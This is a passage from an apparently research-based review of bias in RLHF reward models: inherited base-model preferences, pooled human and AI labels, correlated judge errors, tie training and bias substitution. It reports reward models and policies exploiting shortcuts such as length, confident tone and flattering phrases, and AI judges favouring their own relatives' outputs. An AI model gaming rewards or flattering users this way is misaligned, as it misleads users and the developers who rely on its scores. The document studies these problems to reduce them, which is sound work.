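Fein and colleagues did not measure the bias in the training data, so the rates do not show how much of the deference came from preference labels. The three Skywork models had the same training data, but the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model accepted wrong suggestions in 43.1% of cases and the 8-billion-parameter one in 23.7%. If the labels alone determined the bias, the two models should have been about equally biased, so the smaller model's extra deference probably comes from its limited ability to recognise a correct answer.

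Fein and colleagues also found that putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers lowered the same models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. On school mathematics problems, the DeBERTa model favoured longer answers, but several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to curation meant to remove the preference for length. A reward model can therefore learn a bias against a feature from its data, as well as for it.

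### Preferences from the base model

A reward model can also have a bias that did not come from its preference data. Developers build it from a base model, a language model already trained on vast amounts of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of the base model's preferences remain in the reward model. They trained reward models on two base models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, using identical preference pairs and settings. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

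Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The preference data was the same, so it cannot explain the difference. The two base models already differed in this way before preference training.

More preference data reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. Christian and colleagues trained on sets of about 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and the two kinds of reward model became similar only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both at that size. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's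 abilities, which may also have preserved its preferences.

Within a single training run on about 77,000 pairs, the difference narrowed over the first third and then stayed about the same. More data may not remove an inherited preference if the pairs contain little information about it. For example, few preference pairs indicate whether freedom is better than love, so a reward model may keep its base model's answer.

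### Excess reliance and reliance that the labels support

These results help to explain an apparent conflict between two earlier findings. Wang and colleagues saw their reward models rely less on style as the number of forum votes grew. Moya and colleagues proved that reliance on a spurious feature can persist with unlimited data. Both can be right if a reward model's reliance on a feature has two parts:

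reliance = excess + label-supported reliance.

Label-supported reliance is the weight a reward model would still give a feature if it could measure quality perfectly and had unlimited pairs from the same source. This weight remains because the labellers themselves reward the feature. Any weight above that level is excess reliance. It arises when the model uses a feature such as length as a proxy for a quality it cannot yet detect, or when it retains a preference from its base model.

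The earlier example, in which length had a correlation of 0.8 with true quality and the model measured quality imperfectly, can be extended to show both parts. Let e be the size of the model's error. If labellers also add a bonus b for each unit of length, the best prediction of their preferences gives length a weight of

0.8 × e² / (0.36 + e²) + b.

The first term is the excess, and b is the part the labels support. The table shows how the weight on length changes as the model gets better at measuring quality.

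| Error in measuring quality (e) | Weight on length, no bonus | Weight on length, bonus of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Wang and colleagues' experiment resembles moving down the table, while Moya and colleagues' theorems apply within a single row because they assume fixed features. If voters themselves favor length, the weight on length in Wang and colleagues' models should eventually stop falling, but the experiment does not show at what level.

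How quickly the excess disappears should depend on how many pairs contradict the shortcut. The forum votes contained many such pairs, while the data in Moya and colleagues' test of a small neural network contained hardly any.

A reward model can also start with a weaker preference than its labels support. Zhang and colleagues' baseline had almost no preference for lists, and adding labels that unanimously favoured lists brought its preference closer to that of the labels. In their experiment, the number of biased pairs and their share of the dataset rose together. If a developer kept the share at 0.7% and made the dataset ten times larger, the number of biased pairs would rise from about 500 to 5,000, and the preference for lists would probably increase. More data from the same source could therefore make a reward model more biased when a feature is rare but its labels strongly favour one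 side.

The division into two parts is an inference from separate experiments, and none of these teams measured both parts in one reward model. A direct test would use a gold reward model to generate the labels, so the experimenter could control the bias exactly. One set of labels would have no bonus for length, and another would add 0.3 to the log-odds for each unit of extra length. The experimenter would train reward models of at least two sizes on each set, increasing the data from 10,000 pairs to several million.

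The measurement could use ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in a spurious feature. Any score difference within a tie shows reliance on that feature. Moya and colleagues measure reliance in language models by averaging the squared differences over a set of ties. Keeping the sign of each score difference and dividing it by the difference in length would suit this test better, because the result would be directly comparable to the bonus of 0.3.

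If the division is correct, the measured bonus should fall towards 0 with the unbiased labels and towards 0.3 with the biased ones as data is added. If it fell well below 0.3 with the biased labels, more data could remove more of a bias than the theory allows. If it levelled off well above 0 with the unbiased labels, even in the larger models, then some of the excess would remain despite more data too, perhaps because the models could not learn to recognise quality from preference pairs alone.

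## Whether more annotators or AI judges cancel the bias

When a reward model relies on a feature because the labels favour it, that reliance depends on who supplied the labels. A developer might therefore hope to remove it by pooling labels from many different people, so that one person's preference for long answers offsets another's preference for short ones.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose that each labeller's error on a pair has variance σ², and that the errors of any two labellers have correlation r. The average of n labels then has an error variance of

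σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

The (1 − r) term shrinks as n grows, but the r term does not. The table gives the remaining variance as a fraction of σ².

| Labels averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

When r is 0.3, going from 10 labels to 1,000 lowers the variance only from 0.37 to 0.30. Even unlimited labels would lower it no more than 1/r, or about 3.3, independent labels would.

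The formula describes how labellers' errors vary around their mean. Adding labellers averages out this variation but does not reduce the mean error of the population they come from. Suppose that labellers lean towards longer answers by 0.3 log-odds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between people. Four randomly chosen labellers will typically have an average lean between 0.1 and 0.5, and 100 will typically have one between 0.26 and 0.34.

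A reward model learns labellers' shared errors when those errors follow a feature that recurs across pairs, such as length. If many labellers misread the same ambiguous question, a majority vote on that question will be wrong, but the error may have little effect on a reward model that also learns from thousands of other questions.

### Human labellers under shared conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a reason to expect human raters' errors to be correlated. Companies often hire raters through a few vendors, so many raters may work in the same region, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material. If these conditions make them favour consoling answers, the average label shifts. In the earlier example, the average moved from 0.50 to 0.53, or 0.12 in log-odds, and it would move just as far if the raters' errors were independent.

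Correlation between raters' errors mainly makes the shift harder to measure. If raters work in equal clusters of m people and errors within a cluster have correlation ρ, then N raters are equivalent to N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) independent ones. For example, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 48 independent raters.

Agreement checks could miss such a shift if most raters on a project share it, because they would agree with one another and an unaffected rater would look unreliable. Policy training could then enlarge the effect. In the standard idealised form of RLHF, changing the score difference between two responses by Δr multiplies the odds of one over the other by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a Δr of 0.12 and a λ of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

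Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a framework and an audit plan, but no data. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, so the value of 0.1 is only an illustration. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. An auditor with access to companies' internal records could check whether a rater's choices drift as exposure to distressing material accumulates. If the choices stayed stable after allowing for changes in topics and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. Their proposed pilot uses public models and would only test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable.

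### Different preferences in one score

Pooling can also go wrong when every labeller is sincere, as in the earlier example where a majority with mild preferences outweighed a minority with strong ones. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or income. In their example, a college admissions chatbot trained mostly on feedback from high-income students learns not to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

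Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of votes it wins against the others. They assume that the comparisons cover all pairs of responses equally and that the reward model can give each response any score.

Borda count can give a response a higher score than one that most labellers prefer to it. Suppose that 60% of labellers rank a direct answer first, a cautious answer second and a refusal last. The other 40% rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the direct answer last. The direct answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative. The cautious answer wins 40% against the direct answer and 100% against the refusal, an average of 70%, so it gets the higher score. If the dataset contained no refusals, the direct answer would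 score higher.

The cautious answer may be a sensible compromise, but the developer did not deliberately choose a rule that favours it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes two further risks of this kind of averaging. Rare but important preferences can disappear, and labellers who understand the rule can gain influence by choosing their labels strategically.

Pooling works better when labellers' differences resemble noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if individual departures from a response's average value are independent and follow the same ordinary distribution, such as a normal one, for every response, then the reward model orders responses by their average value. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because one piece of information matters far more to one group than to the others.

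They also tested pooling on HH-RLHF, in which some labels are for helpfulness and others are for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each kind of label and one on both. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful, each paired with a safe response and a harmful one.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
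|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model fell between the other two on both measures. Averaging the two goals led it to score the harmful response higher in a quarter of cases, presumably because that response was more helpful.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each response. When one of these models scored responses by the low end of the range, it rated the harmful response higher in 13.4% of cases and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness. The method detects conflict between labels, so it would probably not help with a bias that all labellers share.

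### What AI labels change

To collect AI preference labels, a developer gives a language model a prompt, several responses and instructions for judging them, then records its choice or ranking. The instructions may include a constitution, which is a written set of principles for how an AI system should behave. Under fixed settings, a model's judgments vary less than those of a tired or distracted person. But if one model labels a million pairs, the labels all come from what is in effect a single labeller, and the whole dataset takes on that model's bias.

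Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested whether written principles prevent such a bias. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 scoring criteria and used 89 of them. Three open models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, each scored candidate responses on these criteria and ranked the responses using the constitution as a guide. For each model, the team then fitted a reward model that predicts the rankings from a weighted sum of the scores.

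The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to Gemma's rankings had a positive weight on sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Including a principle in the constitution therefore did not guarantee that a judge's labels would follow it. Because the weights differed in sign, pooling the three judges' rankings might have cancelled some of the bias, but Gaebler and colleagues did not test this.

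Because sycophancy had its own weight in the reward, they could correct it directly by increasing the penalty. Policies trained with the corrected reward changed their ratings of poems, mathematical solutions and arguments less when users said they liked or disliked the work. The team also flipped increasing shares of preference labels towards gender stereotypes in a job recommendation task. As the share rose, policies trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotypical recommendations, while policies trained with criteria-based reward models changed little. The criteria could measure unequal treatment of men and women but not which group a recommendation favoured, so the reward model had little way to learn the stereotype. The approach protects against a bias only if no combination of the criteria can act as a proxy for it.

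### Judges that favour related models

AI judges may also favour text from models related to them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained smaller "student" models on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against one another.

Their score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If a student gets a 60% win rate from its own judge and 40% from the other, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. For each pair of judges, the team averaged the excess over the two students. The result ranged from 16% to 28% for pairs that included Gemini but was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Two judges can score near zero and still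 be biased, because the score cannot detect a bias they share.

The bias was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers. It averaged 23.6% when the two were the same model, 8.9% when they were different models from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series of the same family. The bias was 5.2% in the experiment closest to the use of AI labels in preference training, where the related model only chose between responses and the student learned from those choices. That experiment used direct preference optimisation, so it did not measure the bias of a separate reward model.

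The judges were poor at recognising their students' answers, so deliberate favouritism is unlikely. Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the excess for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

### Panels of AI judges

A panel of different models might average out one judge's bias. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people.

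The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so nine votes were worth only 2.2 independent ones. Five votes were worth 2.0, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On another 1,000 preference pairs, from RewardBench, nine votes were again worth about 2.0. The panel was right on 92.7% of these pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%.

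Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation, and the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli also tried more elaborate ways of combining the votes, but the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent votes would have achieved.

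Human panels seemed to do better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same kinds of task are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. The estimate assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that the human majority is correct, so it cannot reveal a mistake that most people make.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation, 0.21, in a panel of ten judges, which used five small open models with two prompts each. The ten votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were 91% to 93% accurate on a newer version of RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

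Errors in the benchmark's labels might explain part of that high correlation. If 4% of the reference labels are wrong and three judges make independent mistakes on 5% of pairs, each judge appears to be 91% accurate. But on the mislabelled pairs, the judges usually give the same correct answer and so all appear to be wrong, which produces an apparent correlation of about 0.40. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference labels and found little effect on the estimate for the small models. Those models made far more mistakes of their own, so this result is weak evidence about the more accurate judges.

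Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six strong ones. The strong and weak judges' errors were nearly uncorrelated (0.07), and the addition raised the worth of the panel's votes from 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. The benefit depended on the test. On RewardBench, the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three most accurate judges. On a set of safety preferences, where those three judges averaged only 71% accuracy individually, the mixed panel's majority vote was 71.3% accurate and theirs was 68.0%.

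These experiments measure agreement with reference labels, not how much of the shared error follows features such as length, so a correlation of 0.56 does not mean that a reward model would learn a large bias. Hossain and colleagues trained small policies on labels that judges had agreed on, some of which were wrong. When at least 20% of the labels were wrong, the policies separated good responses from bad ones less strongly, but the change in their accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

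### Mixing human and AI labels

People and AI judges may have different biases, so combining their labels could help. For example, if people favour longer answers by 0.4 log-odds and an AI judge favours shorter ones by 0.2, the biases roughly cancel in a dataset with one human label for every two AI labels. Choosing the right ratio requires an estimate of both biases, and a mixture that cancels a preference for length may leave a preference for flattery that people and the judge share.

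Evidence suggests that human annotators and AI judges sometimes share a bias. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, style control made a large difference on both crowd votes and GPT-4's labels, so pooling the two sources would probably not remove a preference for style. By contrast, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that people were, on average, slightly averse to features that reward models favoured.

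AI labels can still be very useful, because the strongest judges are accurate enough on RewardBench for many questions with clear answers. The Gemini labels and the Skywork filtering described earlier both worked better when trusted labels guided them. Without human guidance, one round of Skywork's AI filtering gained only 0.1 points.

A few human labels can also correct a judge's favouritism. Li, Sun and colleagues tested several remedies on pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured that response than wrongly rejected it. Changing the judge's instructions did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points.

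Another option is to send people only the pairs on which AI judges disagree. In Kohli's sentence test, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and the majority was wrong on about 251 of those. They were unanimous on the other 319 and wrong on about 29. If people had settled every disagreement correctly, the number of errors would have fallen from 280 to 29. People would still have had to judge two-thirds of the items, though judges that agree more often would leave them fewer. All nine judges made the remaining 29 errors, so to find them people would also have to check some of the unanimous verdicts.

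## Which added comparisons reduce a bias

More votes from people or AI judges who share a preference for long answers only confirm that preference. To weaken it, a developer has to add comparisons in which the longer answer is no more likely to be preferred than the shorter one, or is less likely to be. Moya and colleagues propose a method called tie training, which adds ties and picks the preferred response in each by coin toss.

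### How a tie changes the weights

Suppose that a reward model adds w_Q to the score for each unit of quality and w_L for each unit of length. The two responses in a tie are equally good, so their score difference is m = w_L × d, where d is the difference in length. Averaged over the coin toss, the loss is

½ × log(1 + exp(−m)) + ½ × log(1 + exp(m)).

This is lowest when m is 0, which requires w_L to be 0. With w_L = 0.5 and d = 2, m is 1 and the average loss is 0.81, compared with 0.69 at the minimum. The slopes of the average loss show how training pushes each weight:

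slope for w_L = ½ × tanh(m/2) × d

slope for w_Q = ½ × tanh(m/2) × 0 = 0.

Here tanh(m/2) is twice the predicted probability that the longer response wins, minus 1. In the example, tanh(m/2) and the slope for w_L are both 0.46, so training lowers w_L. If the coin flip selects the longer response, the label pushes w_L up with a strength of 0.54. If it selects the shorter one, the label pushes w_L down with a strength of 1.46, which is larger because the model gave that outcome a lower probability. Neither label changes w_Q.

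The ties must be decided by coin toss, because the usual labellers would often pick the longer response, and the added pairs would then reinforce the bias.

Ordinary pairs still push w_L up, so the final weight is a compromise. In the small-difference setting described earlier, if length and quality are uncorrelated, adding ties multiplies the weight on length by

1 / (1 + R × ties / ordinary pairs),

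where R is the average squared length difference in the ties divided by that in the ordinary pairs. With 3,000 ordinary pairs, 1,000 ties and an R of 5, the weight falls to 38% of its original value. If the developer then collects another 27,000 ordinary pairs and no more ties, it climbs back to 86%. Ties therefore change the infinite-data solution, but the change depends on their share of the dataset, and a developer who keeps buying ordinary pairs has to keep adding ties.

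When length and quality are correlated, adding ties also changes the weight on quality, because the model has to rely more on quality to fit the ordinary pairs. Suppose that preferred responses exceed rejected ones by 0.4 on average in both features, and that the average product of the two differences is 0.5. Without ties, each feature gets a weight of 0.53. If there are as many ties as ordinary pairs, and their length differences are typically the same size, the weight on length drops to 0.23 and the weight on quality rises to 0.69. A general penalty on large weights would shrink both.

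The responses do not have to be exactly equal in quality. If they differ by 0.2 units in quality and 2 units in length, the pair pushes the quality weight a tenth as hard as the length weight. That smaller push may still do some harm, because a random label is noise when one answer is better.

### Tests of tie training

When Moya and colleagues tested a small neural network, the gain in accuracy on reversed data described earlier was hardly visible with small training sets, because random estimation error was then the larger problem. The network was also more accurate when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they opposed it. Ties reduced that gap from about 70 percentage points to 45, so the network still relied a good deal on the spurious features.

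For the language model that chose between hotels, the team built ties from pairs of hotels that were nearly equal in value but differed as much as possible in irrelevant details.

| Relation between irrelevant details and the right choice | Ordinary pairs only | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Absent | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on familiar data did not fall, and most of the loss on reversed data disappeared. The model did better with the irrelevant details reversed than with them absent, which would not be expected if it had only stopped using them, so the test sets may differ in difficulty.

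Conditions in the hotel experiment were favourable because the experimenters knew every irrelevant detail and could calculate each hotel's value, whereas nobody can calculate whether two pieces of advice are equally good. Ties also made up 70% of the training data, by the paper's definition of the mixture, and the team had not tuned that proportion.

### Choosing ties by score gap

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues try to get the same benefit from fewer ties. Some ties are useless for training because the model already scores the two responses equally, so m is 0 and the slope for w_L is also 0.

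The team makes each candidate tie by taking the preferred response from an ordinary pair, altering its spurious features, and pairing the altered version with the original. A model trained only on ordinary pairs scores both versions. The team keeps the candidate ties with the largest score gaps and trains a new model on them and the ordinary pairs.

A tie with a larger gap changes the model more, and the gap also suggests that the two responses differ in features the model relies on. If spurious differences are normally distributed and follow the same pattern in the ties as in the ordinary data, a tie's expected effect is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the gap. A tie with a gap of 2 then has about 3.3 times the expected effect of a tie with a gap of 1, and about 12 times that of a tie with a gap of 0.5.

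The team compared this rule with random selection in four settings and tested each model on data with the spurious correlation reversed. In the emoji task, the safer of two responses was always preferred, and it usually contained more emojis in the training data but fewer in the test data.

| Setting | Ties chosen by score gap | Random ties they matched or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | about 300 |
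| Small neural reward model | 500 | 1,500 |
| Language model, hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Language model, emojis | 500 | 750 |

Selecting ties by score gap therefore reduced the number of ties needed by between a third and two-thirds. With 500 ties on the hotel task, accuracy was 92.1% with this method and 74.6% with random selection. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%, so many errors remained even with well-chosen ties.

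Another rule takes more computation and directly estimates each tie's effect on the model's reliance. It can identify the few ties that would increase the reliance, which exist because training adjusts all the weights together. In the linear experiment, it correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 99.8% of ties. The score-gap rule needs only the model's scores, and it worked about as well in most settings and better on emojis.

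With real text, though, choosing the largest gaps could be risky. A rewrite meant to change only the style may introduce a factual error, and a good reward model will rightly score the two versions far apart. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 candidate ties are faulty in this way, with gaps that average 2 and have a standard deviation of 1, while the gaps of valid ties are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. About three-quarters of the 500 largest gaps would then belong to faulty ties, and random labels on them would teach the reward model to ignore the errors. Moya and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by controlling the features they alter, but they acknowledge that natural preference data would need rewrites that preserve quality, and that their method does not provide them.

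### Keeping the label and moving the feature

A developer can also add counterfactual pairs, in which only one feature changes. Moya and colleagues cite one such method for length, by Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), which trains on many tie-like comparisons. Other added pairs can keep a clear preference. If a correct long answer beat an incorrect short one, the developer can shorten the correct answer and pad the incorrect one without changing which is better. Training on the new pair raises the weight on correctness and lowers the weight on length.

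A tie has no effect once a weight reaches zero, but these pairs can push the weight past zero. If the better answer in a dataset is usually the shorter one, the reward model will learn to prefer shorter answers.

An experiment on flattery in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening. The researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one response in a chosen share of their training pairs and varied how often that response was preferred. They then tested an ordinary reward model on clean pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the worse response. The results below are for training sets in which 80% of the pairs contained the phrase.

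| How often the phrase was in the preferred response | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pairs | 82.3% | 86.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy with the phrase in the worse response | 90.7% | 85.3% | 79.7% |

At 70%, the phrase lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.7 points. At 50%, it changed accuracy by only 1 point, which fits the argument for ties. At 30%, the reward model did 8.4 points better with the phrase than without it, because it had learned to penalise the phrase. This looks like robustness only because the phrase appeared just in wrong answers in the test. The same reward model would presumably also penalise a correct answer that began by agreeing with a user who was right. A developer who adds pairs to counter a bias should therefore aim for balance, and test the reward model with the feature in the better response as well as in the worse one.

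Deleting biased pairs can also produce balance, but it loses information. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a reward model trained without the format-biased pairs chose bold text 49.0% of the time and lists 52.5%, close to the ideal of 50%. But its accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points on each of the four parts of a filtered version of RewardBench.

### Changing the training objective instead

Developers can leave the pairs alone and change what training rewards. Li and colleagues' own method trains a small classifier alongside the reward model. The classifier tries to tell from the reward model's internal representation of a pair which response has the unwanted feature, for instance which one is longer. The reward model learns to predict the preference labels while making the classifier's task harder:

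total loss = preference loss + λ × estimated information about the feature.

The information term estimates mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It can detect curved relationships that an ordinary correlation misses. A larger λ removes more of the feature but impairs preference learning more.

When 80% of the pairs contained the flattering phrase and it favoured the preferred response 70% of the time, this method reached 86.2% accuracy on the adversarial pairs, compared with 79.7% for the ordinary reward model. The improvement was smaller for length, where the correlation between score and length on a benchmark fell from 0.53 to 0.47. Part of the remaining correlation may be legitimate. Policies trained with the debiased reward model wrote somewhat shorter answers and averaged 66.2% accuracy on nine standard tests, compared with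 62.8% for the baseline.

The method reduced the preference for bold text to 51.2%, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary reward model, and the preference for lists to 52.0%, compared with 92.5%. Three of the four RewardBench scores rose. However, the ordinary model's percentages are identical to those Zhang and colleagues reported for a different training mixture, so the comparison may not be like for like.

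Ties need no change to the loss and no λ, but the developer still has to choose what share of the data they make up. The new objective needs a label for which response has the feature, but no rewritten responses. Both methods require someone to decide which feature to remove.

### When one bias replaces another

*Reward Bias Substitution* presents the main objection to all of these methods. Because spurious features tend to be correlated, removing one may make the reward model or policy rely more on the others.

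This could happen with ties. In the earlier example, length has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, and the model's error in measuring quality is 1. Suppose a confident tone has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality and is related to length only through quality. If the developer adds enough ties to remove the targeted features, the best estimate of quality uses the following weights.

| Features that differ in the ties | Quality as the model reads it | Length | Confident tone | Variation in true quality explained |
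|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 77% |
| Length | 0.39 | 0 | 0.37 | 61% |
| Length and tone | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Adding tied comparisons between responses that differ only in length raises the reward model's weight on tone by about 70%. Using ties that also differ in tone fixes this, but each correction makes the model worse at estimating quality in data where the features it removes are still informative about quality.

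Substitution can also occur after the reward model is finished, when a developer subtracts a penalty from its scores. Suppose the score gives length and confident tone a weight of 0.5 each, and the starting policy's longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. In an idealised policy update with normally distributed features and a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the starting policy, average confidence rises by 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 standard deviations. Removing the reward for length raises that increase to 0.5, even though the weight on confidence hasn't changed. If longer answers were instead more confident, with a correlation of 0.5, the same edit would lower the increase from 0.75 to 0.5.

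The paper proves more generally that the same correction to the same reward model can lead to a clean improvement, an improvement with a new bias, a harmful substitution or a plain overcorrection, depending on the starting policy. Scores on a fixed set of responses are identical in all four cases, so a developer cannot use them to predict which one will occur.

The paper's main experiment trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. Each setting had four runs.

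| Penalty per 100 tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated by the policy | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but at the strongest setting the policy became less accurate on open-ended questions and slightly more confident. Sycophancy did not change significantly. The proposed explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models already score confident answers more highly.

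The evidence that accuracy fell at the strongest penalty is convincing, although the size of the drop is uncertain (the 95% interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%). The evidence that confidence replaced length is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the experiment did not test whether the policy had come to depend more on the reward for confidence. The strong length penalty might have damaged the policy's answers in some other way.

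Other results suggest that length corrections can lower accuracy where longer answers are useful. In Li and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a small amount per token from the reward during policy training gave 76.0% accuracy on school mathematics problems, which usually need written steps, compared with 83.9% for the baseline. Scores on a reading test rose, however. *Reward Bias Substitution* also tested a correction that estimates how scores rise with length across a whole set of prompts and subtracts the trend. With one of five reward models, accuracy on mathematics problems under best-of-64 selection fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

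That correction can mislead a developer. Across all prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, often with the direction reversed. Fein and colleagues use another method, which removes a length signal from the reward model's internal representation. On the same prompts, it weakened the within-prompt correlation for all five reward models and improved the selected answers for four of them, so correcting a single bias does not always backfire.

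The evidence for substitution is weaker for added comparisons than for penalties. A penalty lowers the reward for every token, including the useful ones, and leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged. Adding ties retrains the whole model, which can increase the weight on quality as well as on other shortcuts. The paper's impossibility proof applies to direct edits to a reward. For methods that change the training data, the paper argues only that developers need the same kind of evidence. Moya and colleagues' hotel experiment does not settle whether added comparisons cause substitution, because its ties varied several irrelevant details at once and the true preferences were known.

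The paper also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct a bias and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve measured an improvement in the policy's output but did not track a stated set of other biases. These omissions do not show that the corrections failed.

### Biases that nobody has named

Moya and colleagues distinguish cases by how much the developer knows about the bias. If the developer knows which feature is biased, they can build ties between responses that differ in that feature. If they only suspect certain features, such as verbosity, tone or formatting, they can rewrite responses to vary each one while preserving the content. If they have no suspicions, they can pair responses written for other prompts. For example, two answers about gardening are equally useless as replies to a question about tax, but they may differ in length, politeness, layout and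 features nobody has thought of. Such ties may also address the substitution problem, because they act on many features at once.

RRM, Tianqi Liu and colleagues' (2025) method for training reward models, also adds neutral pairs without targeting a particular feature. It gives them soft labels instead of choosing the preferred response by coin toss. With a label of one half for each response, the loss is exactly the average in the formula at the start of this section, so the average update to the weights is the same, without the noise from the toss.

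A reward model may treat length differently in irrelevant answers than in relevant ones, so what it learns from pairs built from unrelated prompts, such as the gardening answers, might not carry over to good tax advice. In their language-model experiments, Moya and colleagues tested ties built around known features, and they describe constructing ties automatically as an open problem.

Developers can also search for biases in a finished reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an automated audit of the Skywork reward model used in its length experiment. The audit compared the reward model's scores with a strong AI judge's verdicts on rewritten responses. Of 17 candidate features, 10 raised the reward model's scores but made the judge's verdicts less favorable. These included an invented quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words, which few developers would have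 thought to check for.

The two examples call for different added pairs. Triple spaces do not change what an answer tells the reader, so a pair that differs only in them should be treated as a tie and labeled at random. An invented quotation makes an answer worse, so the developer should label the version without it as preferred. After retraining, the developer would need to repeat the search on answers from the new policy, since the correction may have made another feature a better way to raise the reward. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy with two different starting policies. Even then, finding no bias would tell the developer only about the features they had measured.

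## Whether higher benchmark scores mean better results in use

Developers usually judge added comparisons by checking if the reward model scores higher on a test. If the test's labels share the bias of the new comparisons, as labels held out from the same data do, the score can rise while the reward model gets worse.

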